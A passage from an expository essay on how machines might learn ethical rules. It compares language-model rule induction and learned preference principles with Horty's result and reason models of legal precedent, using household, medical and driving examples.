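Many of the errors would be impossible for a logic-based learner that returns a shortest rule set. One model explained the observation that Shirley is a borpin by repeating it, which amounts to memorising the example. Another gave the correct rule that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are gompers. A third kind of error was reversing a rule, such as turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats".

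Prompting and training can also change which rules a model prefers. When the prompt contained eight worked examples with trees of the same depth, the models found the simplest answer more often on trees of three and four levels. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11 points on the smallest trees but by only 1.5 points on the largest. So a language model's preference among rules can't be described as precisely as that of Popper or ILASP, because it depends on the prompt and the model.

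The benchmark also rewards broad explanations, which may be a mistake in ethics. Suppose a hospital has let a ward doctor, a pharmacist and an employee of unrecorded position read a patient's file. If doctors, pharmacists and receptionists are all employees, the puzzle has the same form as the rainy one, and the simplest explanation is that every employee may read the file. "Doctors may, pharmacists may, and so may this employee" would score 1/3 for quality, but it wouldn't extend access to receptionists. A model that fails this benchmark by being too specific may be safer to ask about permissions, though it would be no safer about prohibitions.

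### The length of an English principle

Logic-based learners can roughly judge how restricted a rule is by counting its conditions, but counting the words in an English principle does not give a similar estimate. Two of the principles that Findeis and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval, "is more concise and structured" and "presents ambiguous or non-committal language", have five words each. GPT-4o-mini found the first relevant to 98.6% of the 648 pairs and the second to 0.2%, which is one pair (own arithmetic).

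Length is also a poor guide to what people consider a good explanation. Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate degrees to choose among three explanations for each of 100 puzzles, and told them to prefer a concise one. Sun and Saparov's quality score matched the people's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule of thumb based on length and 33% for guessing.

A list of short principles can therefore be a list of memorised cases. In one run by Clifford and colleagues, DeepSeek v3.1 learned from 520 AlpacaEval pairs. The median principle among the 30 selected applied to about two of those pairs and was right every time. The principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs but 59% on 128 new pairs, and at least half of them didn't apply to any new pair. Findeis and colleagues guard against this by requiring a principle to be relevant to a tenth of the pairs. That requirement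 also excludes obligations that rarely come up, such as the duty to save a person who has stepped into the road.

"Follow the majority of the principles" is a short instruction in English, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles, if $d$ is odd. For 29 principles that is 16,384. A tree for "follow the most reliable principle that applies" needs only 59 (own arithmetic). A learner that prefers small trees will therefore tend to conclude that one principle overrides the others, even if the judges were weighing them all. MedEthEx had the same difficulty with the rule that adds up harm and lost benefit.

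### Vague principles and the model that applies them

An English principle yields a verdict only once a person or model decides what its words mean in the case at hand, whereas a logical rule yields the same verdict in every program that runs it correctly.

Suppose a language model learned the care robot's rule from the judge's three verdicts and proposed "Tell when disclosure is appropriate". If a second model judged the three requests again from that principle, it would probably permit the doctor with the patient's consent and forbid the other two, so the principle would fit all the judged cases. But the principle leaves open whether a doctor needs consent and whether a neighbour with consent may be told. The second model would answer these questions from its own sense of what is appropriate. A nurse could see that "permitted if daytime" is wrong, but she would find nothing to object to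 in "when appropriate".

The same thing can happen with real judgments. When Findeis and colleagues asked GPT-4o only for the best answer, it agreed with 73% of the AlpacaEval choices, compared with 68% for the learned lists of principles. The rule "select the better answer" would therefore seem to fit the data better than those lists, although it doesn't specify what the annotators valued. For the reversed judgments, Findeis and colleagues swapped each of the model's unaided choices, which is roughly what "select the worse answer" would do. The swapped choices matched 72% of the verdicts, compared with 66% for the learned lists.

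The researchers instruct the model to choose at random when no principle applies, but it is also doubtful that it does. Findeis and colleagues say their main prompt relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the list. For the Chatbot Arena user, they used a stricter prompt, which forbids the model to follow its own opinion. Even so, the model reproduced all 12 judgments using a list about anachronisms, exercise and the word "plagiarism". If those principles applied to only three pairs and the model guessed on the other nine, its chance of getting all nine right would be 1 in 512 (own arithmetic). More likely, the model read the principles very broadly or used its own judgment, which matched ten of the 12 choices when it was given no principles.

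The model can also fill gaps in the opposite direction. On reversed AlpacaEval, removing near-duplicate principles made the results slightly worse. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles that go against the model's habits may bring out an "opposite persona", so that it also reverses its choices in cases no principle covers. If so, the model uses the list more as a hint about which character to play than as a set of rules.

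Clifford and colleagues tried to make the principles predict people's choices with less reliance on a model's interpretation. They discarded weak candidates early and had a model rewrite middling ones after showing it where they succeeded and failed. Before the change, a model that read the whole list matched people's choices on 64.5% of new pairs, and a majority vote of the principles matched 60.7%. Afterwards the figures were 65.5% and 64.6%, so the model's freedom to interpret the list no longer added much.

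But a model still has to cast the votes. One of the rewritten principles favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Like the chatbot's logical rules, it has a default and an exception, but a model has to decide which information is essential and how much detail is excessive. Different models agreed only 73% of the time on which answer a principle favoured, hardly more than before the rewriting.

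When a reader has to fill gaps in a rule, a good verdict is evidence of the reader's judgment, not of the rule's quality. Filling gaps may be what any competent judge does. A court applies words such as "reasonable" without a definition, and a sensible reader might handle the neighbour's request better than a rigid rule about consent would. But if a hospital replaced the model that applies its list, the robot's behaviour could change even if the list stayed the same.

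Clifford and colleagues suggest that if a verdict changes when another model applies the same list, the list hasn't settled that case and a person should review it. This method finds separating cases without a second list, which neither MedEthEx nor GenEth could do. It misses gaps that the models fill in the same way, which may happen when their training is similar. Their agreement would then make a vague principle look precise.

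## Precedent: deciding only what earlier cases settle

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, much of the law comes from past court decisions rather than legislation. An earlier decision, or precedent, binds later courts in sufficiently similar cases. When no precedent settles a case, a judge decides it, and that decision becomes a new precedent. A program could store judged cases and use them as precedents. It would act where they settle the verdict and leave every other case undecided, so it would never have to choose among rival sets of rules.

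### How one decision limits the next

Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, illustrates the practice with a household in which Jack and Jo have agreed to respect each other's decisions about their children. One night Emma, who is nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV. Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo agrees because Emma is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same question. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework.

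Max can complain that Jo's decision created a rule that lets children of nine or over stay up. Some legal theorists would agree with him. On the more common view, Jack may *distinguish* the two cases by pointing to a relevant difference, unfinished homework, which then becomes an exception to the rule.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, argued that a rule can bind later courts even though they can rewrite it. They may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still give the original result in every earlier case that relied on it. Jack's exception meets both conditions. "Girls can stay up" fails the first, because it would also let a seven-year-old girl stay up. "Children of nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up" fails the second, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

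### The result model and the reason model

Horty's two formal models describe a situation by its *factors*, features that each favour one side. For a situation $X$ and a side $s$, let $X^s$ be the factors in $X$ that favour $s$, and $X^{\bar s}$ the factors that favour the other side.

In the *result model*, an earlier case $X$ decided for side $s$ settles a new case $Y$ for the same side if

$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

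An earlier case settles a new one only if the new case has every factor that favoured the earlier winner, and no factor against that side that the earlier case lacked. The new case is then at least as strong for that side. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*.

The *reason model* also uses the reason the earlier court gave, a set $R$ of factors taken from $X^s$. By deciding as it did, the court ranked $R$ above all the opposing factors in $X$ taken together. Later courts must not reverse that ranking, so the earlier case settles $Y$ for side $s$ if

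$$R \subseteq Y^s \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}.$$

Only the factors in the stated reason have to recur. Suppose a ten-year-old cousin comes to stay. She has done her homework but not her chores, and she hasn't finished her dinner. In the table, being nine or over and having done one's chores are factors for staying up, and unfinished dinner and unfinished homework are factors against.

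| Child | For staying up | Against | Result model, after Emma's case | Reason model, after Emma's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | nine or over, chores done | dinner, homework | open | open |
| Cousin | nine or over | dinner | open | stays up |

Emma had done her chores, so the cousin's case is weaker than hers, and the result model leaves it open. But Jo gave Emma's age as the only reason, which ranked age above an unfinished dinner. Under the reason model, then, the cousin gets to stay up.

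It leaves Max's case open because unfinished homework is a new factor against him, but it still limits the reasons Jack can give. Jack cannot refuse just because Max didn't finish his dinner, since Jo has already ranked age above that.

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. He argues that courts are best seen as building a shared priority ordering on reasons, not as making and changing rules. Because the models are equivalent, we can also describe the same record as a set of rules that acquire exceptions. Each exception comes from a person deciding an actual case, whereas in inductive logic programming the learner's simplicity bias also extends its rules to cases that no one has considered.

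### A robot childminder

Canavotto, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, and Horty proposed this approach for machines in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports that Canavotto and Horty are developing it with Eric Pacuit, calls it a hybrid, and describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The University of Maryland's notice of a 2023 talk by Canavotto gives a robot childminder as one possible application and also mentions open questions.

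In the household example, four yes/no factors make 16 possible situations. Emma's case settles four of them in the reason model and two in the result model. Jack's refusal ranks unfinished homework above being nine and having done one's chores, which brings the totals to 12 and six (own arithmetic). The four situations still open in the reason model involve children under nine who have done their homework. The robot would ask a parent about these, and neither parent would have to state a general bedtime rule.

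Two parents may also contradict each other. If a record contains two decisions that rank the same reasons in opposite ways, a test that requires new decisions to be consistent with the whole record will reject them all. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), generalises the reason model to such records and argues that the results are still sensible. This matters for any robot that takes instructions from several people, since they will sooner or later disagree, as the Italian courts did about neck pain.

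### The two open medical cases

MedEthEx's dilemma has already been worked out, so it shows how much the models of precedent settle in such a domain. The result model amounts to assuming that a better score never counts against an action, so it leaves open the same two cases as that assumption. In both, accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous would lead to no lost benefit, but it would lead to some harm in one case and severe harm in the other.

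In the reason model, the ethicist also has to give reasons. Suppose that "some harm", "severe harm", "some lost benefit" and "large lost benefit" are factors for trying again, while the patient's refusal and full autonomy are factors for accepting the refusal. The chemotherapy patient's case involved some harm and some lost benefit. Lost benefit alone cannot have been the reason for trying again, because in the case of the patient who refused medicine for a virus, the ethicist had ranked a refusal that wasn't fully autonomous above some lost benefit. The reason must have been either the harm alone or the harm and the lost benefit together.

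If the ethicist's reason was the harm alone, the reason model settles both open cases, and the worker should try again. If the reason was both together, both cases stay open (own arithmetic). Asking the ethicist one more question, "would the harm have been enough by itself?", could therefore have replaced MedEthEx's preference for short rules.

This result depends on how the designers treat degrees. If they instead counted a lower level of lost benefit as favouring acceptance, an open case would contain a factor for accepting, "no lost benefit", that the chemotherapy patient's case lacked. A later judge could then distinguish the two cases whatever reason the ethicist had given. The same happens with any feature that comes in degrees, because a weaker factor for one side is a stronger one for the other. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) reports that when Horty extended his models to such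 features, the reason model became the result model, and suggests a modification that keeps the two models distinct.

### What to do when the record leaves a case open

A worker whose patient refuses a treatment has to do something, even if no precedent applies. Hooker and Kim's point that not choosing is also a choice holds here, so a program that decides only settled cases still needs a plan for the others. It could ask a person, take the most cautious action, go with the majority of the rival rule sets, or follow the shortest rule set.

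| Method | Some harm, no lost benefit | Severe harm, no lost benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ask the ethicists | try again | try again |
| avoid the worst violation of a duty | tie | try again |
| majority of the three possible combinations of verdicts | accept | try again |
| majority of the 64 shortest rule sets | try again | try again |
| the rule set MedEthEx returned | try again | try again |

Asking is the only one of these methods that brings in new information. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a humanoid Pepper robot that starts with no information about which actions it may perform. In each new setting, it asks its human partner which actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted. If it already has a norm for that setting, it updates an interval that represents its uncertainty. The paper leaves experiments on acting by these norms to future work.

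Such a robot could ask fewer questions by using precedent, since it would ask only about cases that earlier answers don't settle. In the medical dilemma it would have to ask at most two questions, and only one if the ethicist says to try again when there is some harm.

But every question interrupts someone. If a robot consults a nurse ten times a night, the nurse may start answering without thinking, and in a system based on precedent a careless answer also decides later cases. Some decisions can't wait for an answer. EthEl may have hours to reach a doctor before a missed dose does any harm, but a car heading for a person has seconds.

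The cautious action suits situations where one option is much easier to undo than the other. Trying again to change a patient's mind means an unwelcome conversation for the patient, whereas accepting a refusal could allow severe harm. On MedEthEx's scale, the worst score for trying again is −1, on autonomy. When severe harm is likely, the worst score for accepting is −2, so trying again is the cautious action. When there is only some harm, both options have a worst score of −1, so neither is more cautious (own arithmetic).

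Choosing the cautious option would also have been wrong in the first judged case. The worker should accept the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, although accepting it scores −2 on harm and trying again never scores below −1. So caution can only fill gaps in the record. It also gives little guidance when both options are dangerous, as they are for the driver who swerves to avoid a person.

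The result of a majority vote depends on which rivals get a vote. Two of the three possible combinations of verdicts on the open cases accept the refusal when there is some harm, which is the opposite of what the ethicists decided, but the 64 shortest rule sets all favour trying again. Machine learning researchers who let rule sets vote can check the accuracy of the result on many test cases, but an ethicist with four verdicts cannot. A vote is more useful for showing that the rivals disagree, and a vote among the 64 would show no disagreement here.

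The shortest rule gives a quick answer that anyone can inspect in advance, and here it matched the ethicists in both cases. It is therefore a reasonable fallback when nobody can answer in time, provided someone has checked what it would do in the open cases. The check is needed because the four-case driving principle was also among the shortest that fit, yet it would have let the car run into a person.

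A sensible program would probably combine these methods. When there is time, it could ask a person and take the more reversible option while it waits, so that a patient's refusal wouldn't become final before the doctor rang back. For decisions that can't wait, the designers could list the likely open cases and put them to a person beforehand. This is feasible for 18 medical cases but much harder for driving.

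### Reasons, factors and gaps

The reason model depends on people stating their reasons accurately, but they often say only what seems worth mentioning. Jo said that Emma could stay up because she was nine. The chores were done, so Jo did not need to think about them, and she might be surprised to learn that her decision also allowed the cousin to stay up. This error has the same effect as a rule that is too general, but it is easier to trace than one caused by a simplicity bias because the robot can name the decision and the reason it relied on.

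A later judge might say that Jo must have meant "nine and chores done". If judges may freely reinterpret earlier reasons, they can always add the remaining factors that favoured the winner, and the reason model then settles only the cases that the result model settles. The designers of a robot would therefore have to decide who may correct a stated reason, and when.

A small change in how the factors are listed can change a verdict. Suppose the engineers record "chores skipped" as a factor against staying up, instead of "chores done" as a factor for it. The cousin's case now has a factor against her that Emma's lacked, so the reason model leaves it open. The result model leaves it open under either description (own arithmetic), because skipping chores weakens a child's case however the engineers record it.

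An unrecorded factor does more harm because a robot compares only the factors on its list. A human judge can notice a feature that no earlier court has mentioned and distinguish the case on that ground. But if nobody had recorded consent, the care robot could treat a request without consent as settled and would not ask anyone.

Later work enriches the list, but people still have to begin it. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023) defends a version of the reason model with intermediate factors, which lie between basic facts and the final question. Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on AI and law, argues that such factors play no part in precedent. In the care robot's vocabulary, "authorised" could be an intermediate factor. Some judgments could settle which requests are authorised, and others what an authorised request allows. But someone would still have to record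 whether the patient consented. WWTF, a Viennese research funder, describes a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis that aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form AI systems can use. The project may help with rules that already exist in writing.

The most serious practical objection is that a few precedents settle very little when there are many factors. Suppose there are ten possible factors on each side, and a judge decides a case in which five from each side are present. Under the result model, that decision settles 1,024 of the roughly one million possible situations, about 0.1%. Under the reason model, if the judge gave a single factor as the reason, it settles 16,384, or 1.6% (own arithmetic). The most useful precedents are those where the winner had few factors and the loser had many,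 because they settle the most new cases.

Under the result model, the six assisted-driving judgments settle 760 of the 3,645 combinations of differentials, or 21% (own arithmetic). GenEth's principle gives the same verdict in all 760 and a clear verdict in 310 more, but gives contradictory verdicts in the rest. The result model avoids these contradictions by leaving those combinations open, including the swerving driver's, but a car that had to ask a person in four out of five combinations would be useless on the road.

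A learner that estimates how much each reason weighs doesn't have these gaps. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit add up the weights of the reasons for and against each action and choose the action with the highest total. Some features only change the weight of a reason. For example, a promise loses its weight if the person you made it to releases you from it. Their program starts with ten sets of weights, scores each by how many judged cases it reproduces, then combines and randomly alters them over 100 rounds, favouring the best.

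They trained it on 200 cases with five possible actions each and tested it on 300 others. Accuracy on the new cases was about 90% with 50 features and above 80% with 100. However, the cases were artificial, and the researchers generated the verdicts with a weighing model of the same kind, so people's verdicts may be harder to predict. Like the precedent models, the program also relies on people to list the relevant features and how they are connected. It returns a single set of weights although others may fit the judged cases equally well, so a robot using it would get some new cases wrong and could not identify which ones to refer to a person.
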